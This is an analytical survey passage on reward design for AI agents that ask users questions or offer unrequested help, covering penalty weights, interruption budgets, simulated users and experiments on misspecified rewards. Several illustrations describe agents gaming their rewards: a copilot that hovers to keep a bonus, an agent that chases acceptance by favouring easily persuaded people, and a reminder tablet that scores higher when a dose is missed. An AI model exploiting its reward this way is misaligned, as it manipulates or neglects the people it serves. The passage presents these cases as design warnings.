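These results depend on what the simulator counts as effort. The simulated user has the full description and can repeat any part of it without effort. A real person who writes eleven words may have left out the rest because they don't know it. A developer might also gladly discuss a design choice that the bug report never mentions, but the agent would lose 0.1 or more for raising it. Sun and colleagues also tested the finished agent with four other language models playing the user. They concluded that its performance varied only slightly,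 and task success did stay between 54.7 and 58.1, but the low-effort share ranged from 74.9 to 89.5 percent depending on the simulator.

### When a flat charge per interaction fails

A simpler way to limit burden is to subtract the same amount for every interaction. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, tried this with

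total = task reward − w × number of user interactions

and report that it failed at each of three values of *w*. Higher charges reduced the interactions, but the agent also solved fewer tasks. They blame the loss of exploration during training and rewards too sparse to teach the agent a better strategy.

For example, suppose an agent early in training gives a correct answer, worth 1 point, once in every twenty submissions, and the penalty per submission, *w*, is 0.1. Each submission gains 0.05 on average and loses 0.1, so training teaches the agent to stop submitting. With more practice, it might have been right half the time, and each submission would have gained 0.5 on average, five times the penalty. But an agent that has stopped submitting never gets the rewards that would have improved it. A penalty that matches what users want from a fully trained agent could therefore still keep an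 agent from learning early in training. Lowering *w* may not help much, because when every attempt in a group fails, the scores differ only by the penalty, and GRPO magnifies that difference.

The proposed remedy, Behavioral Agentic Optimization, sets *w* to zero. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model imitates example conversations written by GPT-4o, in which an agent tracks its hypotheses, revises them after a failure, and plans around the number of turns left. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a small penalty whenever it turns to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between. It receives another penalty if it fails after using up its text allowance on long reasoning.

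The penalty for turning to the user twice in a row is only 0.002 points in the main experiments, so the reward for a correct answer equals 500 such penalties. It probably works because the agent can avoid it by investigating between submissions, whereas the flat penalty applies to every submission, however well prepared.

In Function-Gym, one of three test games, the agent must work out a hidden formula by trying different inputs and then submit the output for a given case. UserRL, in the table below, is an earlier reinforcement-learning method for interactive agents. The trained models have 4 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Sun and colleagues' agent.

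| Method | Solved with one submission | With at most two | By the end | Submissions as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 24% | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| Full remedy | 27% | 54% | 69% | 21% |
| Remedy without the penalties | 33% | 46% | 72% | 38% |
| Remedy without the examples | 24% | 37% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5, not trained on the games | 50% | 69% | 74% | 14% |

Yao and colleagues plot success against the number of submissions allowed and call the curve a Pareto frontier, the set of results where improving one objective would worsen the other. Their method's curve lies above UserRL's, but the designer still has to choose a point on their curve. Dropping the penalties raised final success by almost 3 points but nearly doubled the share of submissions. Raising the 0.002 penalty to 0.005 lowered final success from 69 to 67 percent and the share of submissions from 21.5 to 20.6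 percent.

Each of the two ablations removes one part of the remedy. Neither applies a flat penalty to a model already trained on the examples, so a flat penalty might have worked from that better starting point. Sun and colleagues' per-question penalties worked on a much larger model, and also differed between good and bad questions. The evidence against flat penalties is therefore strongest for small models that rarely succeed at first.

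"User interaction" also has an unusual meaning here. In all three games, only submitting an answer counts as involving the user. In Telepathy-Gym, the agent identifies a hidden object by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, but these count as unpenalized exploration of the environment. An agent that asked ten questions and then submitted one answer would have a user-involvement rate of 9 percent. The measured frontier is between success and requests to check an answer, so it does not show how many clarifying questions a person would tolerate.

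*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) addresses the sparse rewards differently, by giving each question its own credit. A fixed language model estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the user's reply, and the credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. A question whose reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 earns log 3, or about 1.1, before weighting, and one whose reply leaves it unchanged earns nothing. Again, the simulated user knows the true intent, so the agent gets no practice with people who are still deciding what they want.

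### Looking ahead, and choosing the moment

*CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a message by simulating several ways the conversation could continue and averaging the scores of the resulting conversations. It gives no separate bonus for asking a question. According to Yao and colleagues, the score accounts for both task completion and the amount of text.

Suppose each word subtracts 0.001 points. If the agent drafts a letter immediately, the user has to correct it twice, and the conversation ends after 800 words with a result worth 0.8. If the agent first asks who will read the letter, the conversation takes 450 words and the result is worth 0.9. Drafting scores 0 and asking scores 0.45, so the agent learns to ask even though its question adds a few words. Length is a convenient but loose proxy for the burden on the user, since a six-word question like "What was your income in 2019?" might take an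 hour to answer.

Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProActor*, use a weight to control timing. Their agent follows a conversation between, say, a loan officer and a client, and suggests software actions before anyone requests them. The reward is

(1 − λ) × match with reference actions + λ × rating of timing

where a language model supplies the rating, and λ rises from zero to a chosen maximum during training. In tests with five maximum values from 0 to 1, a higher maximum made the timing scores improve faster and the match with the reference actions improve more slowly. Ding and colleagues call it a "speed-control knob".

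On the loan conversations, an agent trained only on the timing rating marked 47 percent of its suggestions as ready to carry out, compared with 16 percent with a maximum λ of 0.3. The match with the reference actions almost doubled, from 0.21 to 0.40, and the rate of false triggers fell from 3.6 to 1.3 percent. However, the main timing measure counts any suggestion made by the time the reference window closes as well timed, so one made far too early gets full credit. The reference actions come from a language model that has read the whole conversation, including what happened later. No loan officer or client judged whether the suggestions were welcome.

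### Where real people agree and disagree

Sun and colleagues tested their agent on 33 people with programming experience. The participants used three anonymised agents on 100 software problems, for 300 sessions in total.

| | Trained agent | Seed-OSS-36B before training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.79 |
| Problems resolved | 71% | 70% | 85% |

Training improved the agent according to both the ratings and the simulator. The agent resolved hardly any more problems than before, so the improvement probably came from how it dealt with people. Participants said it asked about the right amount in 79 percent of its sessions, and they criticised the other two agents more often for asking too little.

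But the trained agent's large advantage over GPT-5 in simulated effort and preferences didn't carry over into the overall rating. GPT-5 resolved more problems, which may have made up for its weaker questioning. The trained agent had learned only to locate faulty functions, but here it had to repair them. The results with real people contradicted the simulation more directly on effort. The trained agent asked almost no high-effort questions in simulation, but with real people it asked more of them than either of the others did. Participants also complained of generic or excessive questions, and of an agent that went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. They could see the full problem description and the correct repair throughout, so they knew at least as much as the simulated user. People with only a vague idea of the fault would presumably have found the questions harder.

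*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests how the choice of simulated user affects the resulting assistant. The team trained the same small assistant against different simulators and kept the scoring rules and judges constant. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user, as in most such work. Another was the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored higher as training progressed, but 283 human participants preferred it to the untrained version only 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the other simulator to the untrained version 58 percent of the time.

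Larger role-playing models didn't help, but giving them varied personalities helped somewhat. On a separate test based on real requests, the two assistants differed most in creative writing and showed no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The coding result is mildly reassuring for Sun and colleagues' software agent, which trained against a role-playing simulator. The reward in this experiment covered the quality of the assistant's responses, with no specific penalty for asking, so the study can't show how well any particular burden weight transfers to people.

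*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course after an agent's mistake where a person might have complained. Agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. An agent trained with such simulated users will overestimate the benefit of asking. As with COACH's prompts, this has the same effect as setting the penalty for asking too low.

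The simulators also rated the agents too highly, with GPT-5.1's overall scores inflated by 18 percent of the rating scale. If a simulator both answers an agent's questions and rates how annoying they are, both errors favour too much asking, and tuning the penalty against the same simulator can't reveal either error.

Training a simulator on human messages doesn't guarantee that it will closely resemble real users. On Zhou and colleagues' 100-point index of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM-8B, built in much the same way as the successful simulator in Suh and colleagues' experiment, scored only 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models. The tasks were different, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but a designer can't assume that the most humanlike simulator will also train the best assistant.

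Simulators also poorly reproduce when people ask for help. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) recorded over 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and noted when they turned to an AI assistant. Their requests came in bursts separated by long gaps, and the standard deviation of the time between requests was more than eight times the mean. When a language model decided at the same candidate moments whether to seek help, the ratio was only 1.4. An agent that learned its timing from the simulated requests would act as if people needed help fairly evenly throughout the day. Real logs are also a limited guide to burden, because they show when people asked for help but not whether they would have welcomed an offer a minute earlier.

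## Interruption budgets: a limit in place of a weight

An interruption budget lets an agent ask up to a fixed number of questions per task, after which it must carry on with what it knows. Many users could set such a limit by saying "ask me at most twice", though few could say whether an unwelcome question is a tenth as bad as a failed task. A designer can impose the budget on a trained model without retraining it with a penalty for each question.

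In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested budgets of one, two and three questions. They still needed a measure of burden to judge the results, and that measure has its own weights.

### What one question costs

Zhang and colleagues count only optional messages, such as clarifying questions, unnecessary confirmations and suggestions that call for a reply. Identity checks and other exchanges that a company's policy requires are free. The attention cost of each optional message is

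1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10)

A language model scores both readability and value. Readability depends on whether the message is clear, short and easy to answer. Value is high only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. The model's input includes the conversation up to the question but not the reply.

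Suppose an online shop's agent sends a customer a wordy message asking which order she wants to return, although she has only one. If the message scores 15 for readability and 4 for value, it costs 1 + 0.25 + 0.6 = 1.85 units. The agent's overall score is

utility = task reward − λ × attention cost

where λ is the weight on the user's attention. Zhang and colleagues use a λ of 0.03 as an illustration, which makes each unit worth 3 points on a 100-point reward scale. The message about the order therefore loses 5.55 points. A perfectly clear and necessary question loses 3, and the worst possible one loses 9.

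The formula cannot penalise one message more than three times as much as another, but finding a three-year-old receipt may take a hundred times as long as answering yes or no. It also penalises pointless questions twice, since they gain no task reward and so would lower utility even without the extra penalty for low value. That extra penalty makes sense only if people find pointless questions more tiring than useful ones.

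### Eight models on a limited number of questions

The main test covered eight language models, from Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-6-Astra, and 382 retail, airline, telecom and online-shopping tasks. Another language model played the customer, who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The agent's instructions included the budget, and software blocked optional questions once the agent had used it up.

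| Budget | Questions asked per task | Attention cost (units) | Cost saved | Task reward (0–100) | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 0% |
| One | 0.84 | 1.2 | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |
| Two | 1.45 | 2.1 | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| Three | 1.90 | 2.8 | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
| No limit | 2.84 | 4.4 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% |

The budgets lowered the reward by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points, so the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of what they earned without a limit. These percentages make the loss look small because they include the 35.4 points the agents earned without asking anything. With a budget of one question, the agents lost about half of the reward that questions add (last column).

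These averages combine very different results across tasks. In online shopping, one question preserved 93 percent of the gain from asking, partly because a single message can ask for size, colour and price together. In the other three settings, it preserved only 20 to 35 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a research task where the user held between 2 and 20 clues. Budgets of one to eight questions cut the attention cost by only 16 percent and lowered the reward by 3.1 points, so at a λ of 0.03 they performed worse than no limit.

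In customer service, telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by 16 percent and lowered the reward by 2.4 points. A budget of three questions cut the attention cost by more than twice as much, with nearly the same loss of reward. However, agents may treat a budget as an allowance to use up. In online shopping, where they asked few questions anyway, a budget of three raised the attention cost by 10 percent. The limit can only reduce questions, so the increase must have come from mentioning the number in the instructions.

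The savings also depend on which messages count. Agents sent about 3.7 required messages per task and fewer optional ones. If each required message also counts as one unit, the savings fall from 73, 52 and 36 percent to 38, 27 and 17 percent. A customer who has to prove her identity and confirm a refund may mind these requests as much as optional ones, even though company policy requires them.

An agent can also get around a limit on messages by bundling several questions into one message. With one question allowed, 64 percent of the optional messages contained more than one question, compared with 53 percent without a limit. Bundling did little to reduce the savings, which were still 68, 47 and 32 percent when each question was counted separately.

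### Which conversations people found tiring

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations to check the attention cost against human judgement. In half of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of optional questions but different attention costs. When the annotators saw a difference, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75 percent of the time.

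The value score accounts for nearly all of this agreement. Used alone, it matched the annotators 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.3 percent for reading effort. This result supports the extra penalty for pointless questions. It is much less informative about the one for reading effort, because the paired conversations hardly differed in readability.

In the other 60 pairs, the number of questions differed, and the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall only 62.5 percent of the time. The number of questions, which is what a budget limits, is therefore a fairly weak guide to how tiring a whole conversation is.

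The annotators only read transcripts and were not themselves interrupted while trying to change a flight. The conversations came from two of the eight models. For the equal-count pairs, the researchers chose conversations whose costs differed by at least half a unit, which makes agreement easier. Agreement about which conversation is worse also can't show whether the surcharges should be 1 or 3, or how many reward points a unit of attention is worth.

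### The weight implied by a budget

An interruption budget implies a value for the user's attention whenever it stops an agent from asking something useful, even though using a budget seems to avoid the need to set that value.

Let V(B) be the highest average reward that an agent can earn with an average of at most B questions per task. If the designer tightens the limit by a small amount δ, the implied weight of a question is about

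[V(B) − V(B − δ)] / δ

which is the reward lost per question removed. Suppose an agent that asks an average of *x* questions earns 40 + 20x − 4x² points. At a limit of 2 it earns 64. Tightening the limit to 1.9 lowers this to 63.56, a loss of 0.44 points for a tenth of a question. As the change gets smaller, the ratio approaches 4 points per question. An agent with no limit and a penalty of 4 points per question would also ask two, because 40 + 20x − 4x² − 4x is highest at x = 2.

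The general method is to add the limit to the objective with a *Lagrange multiplier*, η:

maximise average reward − η × (average number of questions − B)

The term ηB is the same for every policy, so for a given η the agent behaves as if each question had a penalty of η. The multiplier η is also called the *shadow price* of the budget. If the limit in the example were 3, the agent would still stop at 2.5 questions, so the shadow price would be zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that, for problems with limits on accumulated rewards, the penalised problem with the right multipliers has the same best value as the one with limits.

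A weight and a budget that lead to the same number of questions now can lead to different numbers when the agent changes. Suppose a better model gains twice as much from each question, so that it earns 40 + 40x − 8x². With the penalty fixed at 4, it asks 2.25 questions. With the limit fixed at 2, it still asks two, but the implied weight rises to 8. The designer has to decide whether to fix the limit, which reflects the user's patience, or the penalty, which sets the exchange rate between questions and reward.

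Zhang and colleagues' results imply weights for customer service. Compared with no limit, the three budgets lose about 2 reward points for each unit of attention they save, so the break-even λ is about 0.02. Users who value their attention more than that are better off with a budget. Comparing each budget with the next is more informative than comparing them all with no limit.

| Change in budget | Reward gained | Attention cost added (units) | Points per unit |
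|---|---|---|---|
| None to one | 6.9 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| One to two | 3.1 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Two to three | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Three to no limit | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

A designer who sets a budget of two questions implicitly gives the user's attention a weight of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Above about 0.058, the penalty for asking even one question outweighs the benefit. Zhang and colleagues recommend one question at a λ of 0.1, but they compared only budgets of one or more. At that weight, their averages give about 30 points for one question and 35 for none.

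These implied weights depend heavily on how the simulated user behaves. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Astra, a budget of one question lowered the reward by 20 points when the users disclosed only what the agent asked for, or more than 10 points per unit of attention saved. With the benchmarks' original instructions for the users, the loss was only 2.5 points, or about 4 points per unit. The test used 60 tasks, so the figures are imprecise, but the same limit can imply very different weights. Zhang and colleagues don't know which kind of simulated user is more realistic.

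### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

A budget for questions can lead to a compromise that no weighted sum would produce, as with the kitchen tablet's moderate setting. Suppose an agent booking a flight needs both the date and the destination, and knowing only one is of little use.

| Policy | Average reward | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 40 | 0 |
| Ask one question | 46 | 1 |
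| Ask two questions | 60 | 2 |

The agent does best by asking two questions if the penalty is below 10 points per question, and by asking none if it is above 10. At 10, asking two or none scores 40 and asking one scores 36, so no value of the penalty makes the agent ask exactly one question. A limit of one question per task does, and the agent then earns 46.

The answer changes if the limit applies to the average number of questions per task. The agent can toss a coin before each task, asking two questions on heads and none on tails. On average, it asks one question and earns 50 points, which beats asking one question every time. If a designer allows random choices and cares only about averages, the compromise that the weighted sum missed was not the best option. Users may disagree, since in half of the tasks they get twice as many questions as the limit seems to allow.

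Even the right weight doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. At a penalty of 10, always asking two questions, never asking and tossing the coin all have the same score, so an agent that maximises the score could ask two questions every time and break the limit. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the right weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that involves no random choice, but a problem with limits may have only randomised best policies. A weight and a limit lead to nearly the same behaviour when the limit is extreme, because one objective then dominates.

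This is consistent with the zero duality gap. In the example, the maximum of the penalised objective at η = 10 is 40 + 10 × 1 = 50, which is what the coin-tossing agent earns. The multiplier gives the right value but does not determine how often to use each policy.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives a simple problem in which no weighted combination of rewards produces the desired policy. The solution is to add the multipliers to the state and keep updating them while the agent acts. In the flight example, the penalty for asking a question would rise after a task with two questions, until the agent stopped asking, and would then fall until it started again. Over many tasks, the average number of questions per task would settle at the limit.

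Weights are also awkward to tune by hand to meet a limit. Tessler (2018) notes in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that each set of penalty coefficients has its own best solution. A designer who wants an agent to average two questions may have to train one agent after another to find the right coefficient.

Zhang and colleagues' averages include a weak example of a missed compromise. Moving from two questions to three gains 1.7 points per unit of attention, while removing the limit altogether gains 1.8. A user who would accept the third question would therefore do slightly better with no limit, so no value of λ makes three the best budget. The difference is too small to be reliable, but at the five weights they report, the best common budget jumps from two questions to no limit.

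### Pricing a question by what its answer could change

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks but does nothing to help it choose among them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule for language-model agents that compares each possible question with its price:

expected reward after hearing the answer − expected reward from acting now > c

where *c* is the cost of a question. The language model proposes several questions, estimates how likely each answer is, and estimates how the answer would change its beliefs about what the user wants. It asks the question with the largest net gain, and acts when none has a positive one.

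Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability *p*, a correct result is worth S points and a wrong one nothing. A question that would settle the matter is worth S − pS, so the agent should ask when

1 − p > c / S

With *c* = 0.05 and S = 1, the agent should ask until it is 95 percent sure. If the result is worth 10 points, it should ask until it is 99.5 percent sure. Most real questions resolve less uncertainty than this calculation assumes, so the agent will often stop asking earlier.

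Dong and colleagues illustrate the effect with two guessing games. A correct animal earned 1 point, a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05 points in both games. In the animal game, an agent told to continue until it was 90 percent confident needed 17 questions to identify an alpaca. The value-of-information agent stopped after eight, when it was only 55 percent confident but another question was worth no more than the points it would subtract. In the medical game, the agent using the 90 percent rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the other agent asked 13 and changed its answer.

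Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune. But someone still has to choose the penalty per question, *c*, and the rewards of 1 and 10, which together make a correct animal worth 20 questions and a correct diagnosis worth 200. The total penalty also grows linearly, so the twentieth question adds no more than the first. They acknowledge this simplification and leave better models of mental effort to future work.

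The rule also depends on the model's estimates. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, Dong and colleagues compared the rule with the best of several simpler methods, tuned separately for each cost.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

If its estimates are accurate, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking should do at least as well on average as one that never asks. The negative score at 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated what it would learn. Such an error matters little when the penalty is small but lowers the score more as the penalty grows.

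Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this rule in customer service. Compared with unrestricted asking, it took up 4 percent more attention and lowered the reward by 2 points. When they combined it with the same budgets in three GPT models, the agents asked as often as with the budget alone, but their questions were less valuable and the reward was 4.6 points lower for the same amount of attention. This is weak evidence against Dong and colleagues' method, because the adapted version measured how much an answer would increase the agent's certainty and left out the original's main advantage, which was to consider how much the answer would raise the task reward.

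### A six-term reward with limits around it

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, set out a framework for agents that offer help before anyone requests it. It combines weights and limits. At each moment the agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act, and its reward is

task benefit + β × long-term benefit − λ_I × interruption − λ_Q × questioning − λ_E × mistaken actions − λ_P × loss of privacy

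The long-term benefit must be one the user endorses. The term for mistaken actions includes the work of undoing them. The framework gives no values for the weights, and Tang and colleagues recommend either fixing them in advance or reporting the six terms separately.

This sum is subject to three kinds of limit. The agent may take only actions that the user has verifiably authorised, although it may ask for permission. The probability of severe harm must stay below a set level. The user or an institution can also set budgets for interruptions, questions and privacy. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a limit because a large enough benefit could always outweigh a penalty for acting without it. For example, an agent should not access someone's bank account without consent, even if it expects to save them a great deal of money.

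Their budgets apply to discounted averages, whereas Zhang and colleagues' limit applies to every task. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an interruption 14 steps from now counts about half as much as one now. A budget of two then allows an interruption every ten steps, on average, forever, even if the user meant at most two interruptions in total.

Having both a weight and a budget for the same burden can also confuse a designer. Suppose λ_I is 2 and the interruption budget has a shadow price of 1.5, so the agent acts as if each interruption had a penalty of 3.5. If users complain and the designer raises λ_I to 3, the shadow price falls to 0.5 and the agent interrupts just as often as before. Raising λ_I has no effect until it exceeds 3.5, so below that value only a tighter budget will reduce interruptions.

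Tang and colleagues warn against automatically rewarding trust, engagement or acceptance. An agent can raise its acceptance rate by helping people who accept almost anything, or by making "yes" the easiest answer. It also learns nothing about the times it stayed silent when someone would have welcomed help. An agent rewarded for acceptance will favour moments when people are easy to persuade over those when they need help.

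The framework describes these decisions, but no experiment shows that its six terms are the right ones. Of 13 datasets and studies that Tang and colleagues compare in detail, only two measured outcomes for people, and neither followed individuals over the long term. There is little evidence for estimating the weight on long-term benefit.

### Predictable limits and urgent questions

The best argument for a budget is that people can understand and check it. A user who allows two questions knows the agent will ask at most two, but can't interpret a penalty weight of "λ = 0.03" without knowing the reward scale and the agent's estimates. The limit also holds when those estimates are wrong. An agent that overestimates the value of its questions will keep asking despite a moderate penalty, but it can't exceed a budget that the software enforces.

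The same rigidity prevents a budget from adjusting to urgency. Suppose an agent has three chances to ask a question during a task, and each answer is equally likely to be worth 2 points or 10. A penalty of 5 points per question lets the agent ask every question worth 10, but a budget of one question limits it to one, even in the one task in eight where all three are worth 10.

To use the budget well, the agent must also plan ahead. At the last of the three moments, it should ask whatever it can, for an average gain of 6. Keeping the budget at the second moment is therefore worth 6, so the agent should skip a 2-point question there. At the first moment, keeping it is worth 8. The gain needed to justify a question thus falls from 8 to 6 to 0 during the task, whereas a penalty would stay the same. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested may not have planned this way. When they were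 allowed one question, the questions they dropped were mainly the later ones, which suggests that they used the budget early.

To choose questions better, Zhang and colleagues had the agent check each one against a record of what the user had already said. This saved another 13 percent of the attention cost at the same budgets, but lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20 percent of the least valuable questions and 5 percent of the most valuable. In online shopping, the agent often mistook the sizes listed on a product page for the shopper's preference, and so blocked questions that only the shopper could answer. A stricter rule for blocking questions raised the shopping reward by 5.2 points in three models. In development tests the same rule seemed to make retail service worse, so they used it only for shopping.

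Someone also has to choose the budget. At a λ of 0.03, the best budget was three questions for GPT-6-Astra, two for Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for the other five models. Even for a single model, the best budget varies with the task. In telecom support, a second question raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 12.8 points and a third by another 5.9. A user who says "at most one" probably doesn't know that a second question can raise the reward this much, and may have a different kind of task in mind.

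## Experiments on how designers get reward functions wrong

A user who tells an assistant to ask at most one question is guessing at a tradeoff, and the designers of COACH, Friday and Oralytics also chose their weights by judgement. Few researchers have tested how good such judgement is, and most of their experiments used games, driving or simulated robots. The results are still relevant to assistance, because the designers in these experiments also had to decide how many points each outcome should earn. Some of the experiments also had a known goal against which to check the designers' choices.

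### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to train a simulated creature to feed itself. The creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to keep it from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

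A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 percent of participants wrote something more elaborate. The reward functions of 25 participants led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but those of only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53 percent) had written a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted. The test used each participant's own discount factor, which may have caused some of the failures.

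One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though they seem to rank the four situations reasonably. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent arrives before it gets thirsty, eats for about ten steps and walks back hungry and thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 points in 28 steps. If it stays at the water for the same 28 steps, it earns about 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points.

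Most participants (83 percent) chose rewards this way, judging how good each situation was at that moment. Only 30 percent mentioned rewards adding up over time. Regan and Boutilier warned of the same confusion between a reward and its long-term value, and it could easily arise in an assistive agent. Suppose a designer gives the kitchen tablet 0.1 points for every five minutes it leaves the person undisturbed and 1 point for a dose taken, after which the session ends. The tablet then earns 2.4 points for two hours of silence, so it scores higher if the person forgets the dose.

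### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Participants tried about four reward functions each, and most kept editing after they had found one that worked. Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfitted* if it does well with one learning algorithm or setting while another reward function does better across a wider range of them. They retrained agents with each participant's reward functions, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants they could assess, at least one discarded reward function clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. With one of these algorithms, a reward function that one person discarded kept the creature fed for about 28 steps per episode, while the one they submitted kept it fed for 0.2.

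The figure of 15 in 22 probably overstates the fault. "Clearly" meant an advantage of only four steps in 200, and participants competed for a bonus that depended on their own choice of algorithm, so it made sense to fit the reward function to that algorithm. The experiments without participants are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and close to 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.07. For a set of 107 reward functions, tau between the rankings from different learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

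COACH is less prone to this problem than more recent agents because its designers computed its policy from a model instead of training it by trial and error. Sun and colleagues chose their penalties for questions by watching how a model trained with GRPO behaved, so the same penalties might work badly with a different model or algorithm. A simulator can cause the same problem. The one for Oralytics used the same thresholds as the penalty it was meant to test.

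The participants, who included seven advanced undergraduates, all worked on one small puzzle under time pressure. A team designing a care robot would have months, but its problem would be harder because nobody can write down the true goal of a reminder system as simply as "steps without hunger".

### Eight checks on a written reward function

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for faults in reward functions that other researchers had published. They reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail, and proposed eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning. All eight also apply to assistive agents.

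| Check | What it looks for | An assistive example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a means instead of an outcome | A bonus for running water, which COACH's designers could have added after the caregivers' complaint |
| Preference order | A worse outcome scores above one that everyone prefers | COACH loses a point for a prompt that is certain to get the user one step further but doesn't improve the odds of finishing |
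| Implied risk | The weights accept more risk than people do | The missed doses below |
| Loopholes | The agent earns reward in an unwanted way | A Lunar Lander copilot hovers to keep its empowerment bonus |
| Missing objective | Something people value has no term | COACH's reward function ignores scalding water |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same thing | A pointless question lowers task reward and also carries a surcharge for low value |
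| Tuning by trial and error | The designer changes the reward to fix an agent's behaviour | SC raised the cost of a prompt from 0.5 to 0.55 |
| Incomplete description | Others cannot work out the tradeoff | Friday's weights multiply functions that its designers described only in words |

The reward functions in at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a means to good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

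For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to score both, and the crash scored higher in seven of those nine.

### The risk that a weight implies

The two remaining reward functions ranked crashing below staying parked, but they could still accept far too many crashes. The third check finds out how many by asking how likely success must be before a risky option is as good as a safe one. If G is the total reward for an outcome, that probability *p* satisfies

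G(safe option) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure)

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 for a collision. A successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked earns 0. The equation gives *p* = 95/105, about 0.905, which is 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Counting the five kilometres before the crash, driving scores the same as staying parked when the car has one collision every 100 kilometres. If the penalty were 4 instead of 100, the crash would earn 1 point and score higher than staying parked, the fault Knox and colleagues found in the other seven.

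They compared these figures with rough estimates of how often people crash. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would allow a crash rate 2,000 times that driver's. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Suppose an assistant loses 1 point for each prompt and 50 for each missed dose. If a person were certain to miss a dose without 51 prompts, the assistant would let them miss it, because prompting would lose 51 points and staying silent would lose 50. A designer who chose 50 because it sounded like a heavy penalty may not have considered this case.

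The risks of ordinary days matter more. By the threshold rule, a prompt that is certain to prevent a miss is worthwhile only if the chance of a miss is above 2 percent. The assistant therefore never prompts someone who forgets 1.5 percent of the time. Over a year of daily doses, this saves 365 prompts and leads to five or six missed doses. If the person and their doctor would accept only one missed dose a year to avoid those prompts, the penalty for a missed dose should be about 365, over seven times its current value.

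Police collision records and the legal limit on drunkenness provide benchmarks for driving. Prompts have no such benchmark, so someone has to ask the people concerned, and they may not see 51 prompts in one morning as equal to 51 over two months. The check also relies on the user model's probabilities, so it can't reveal errors in them.

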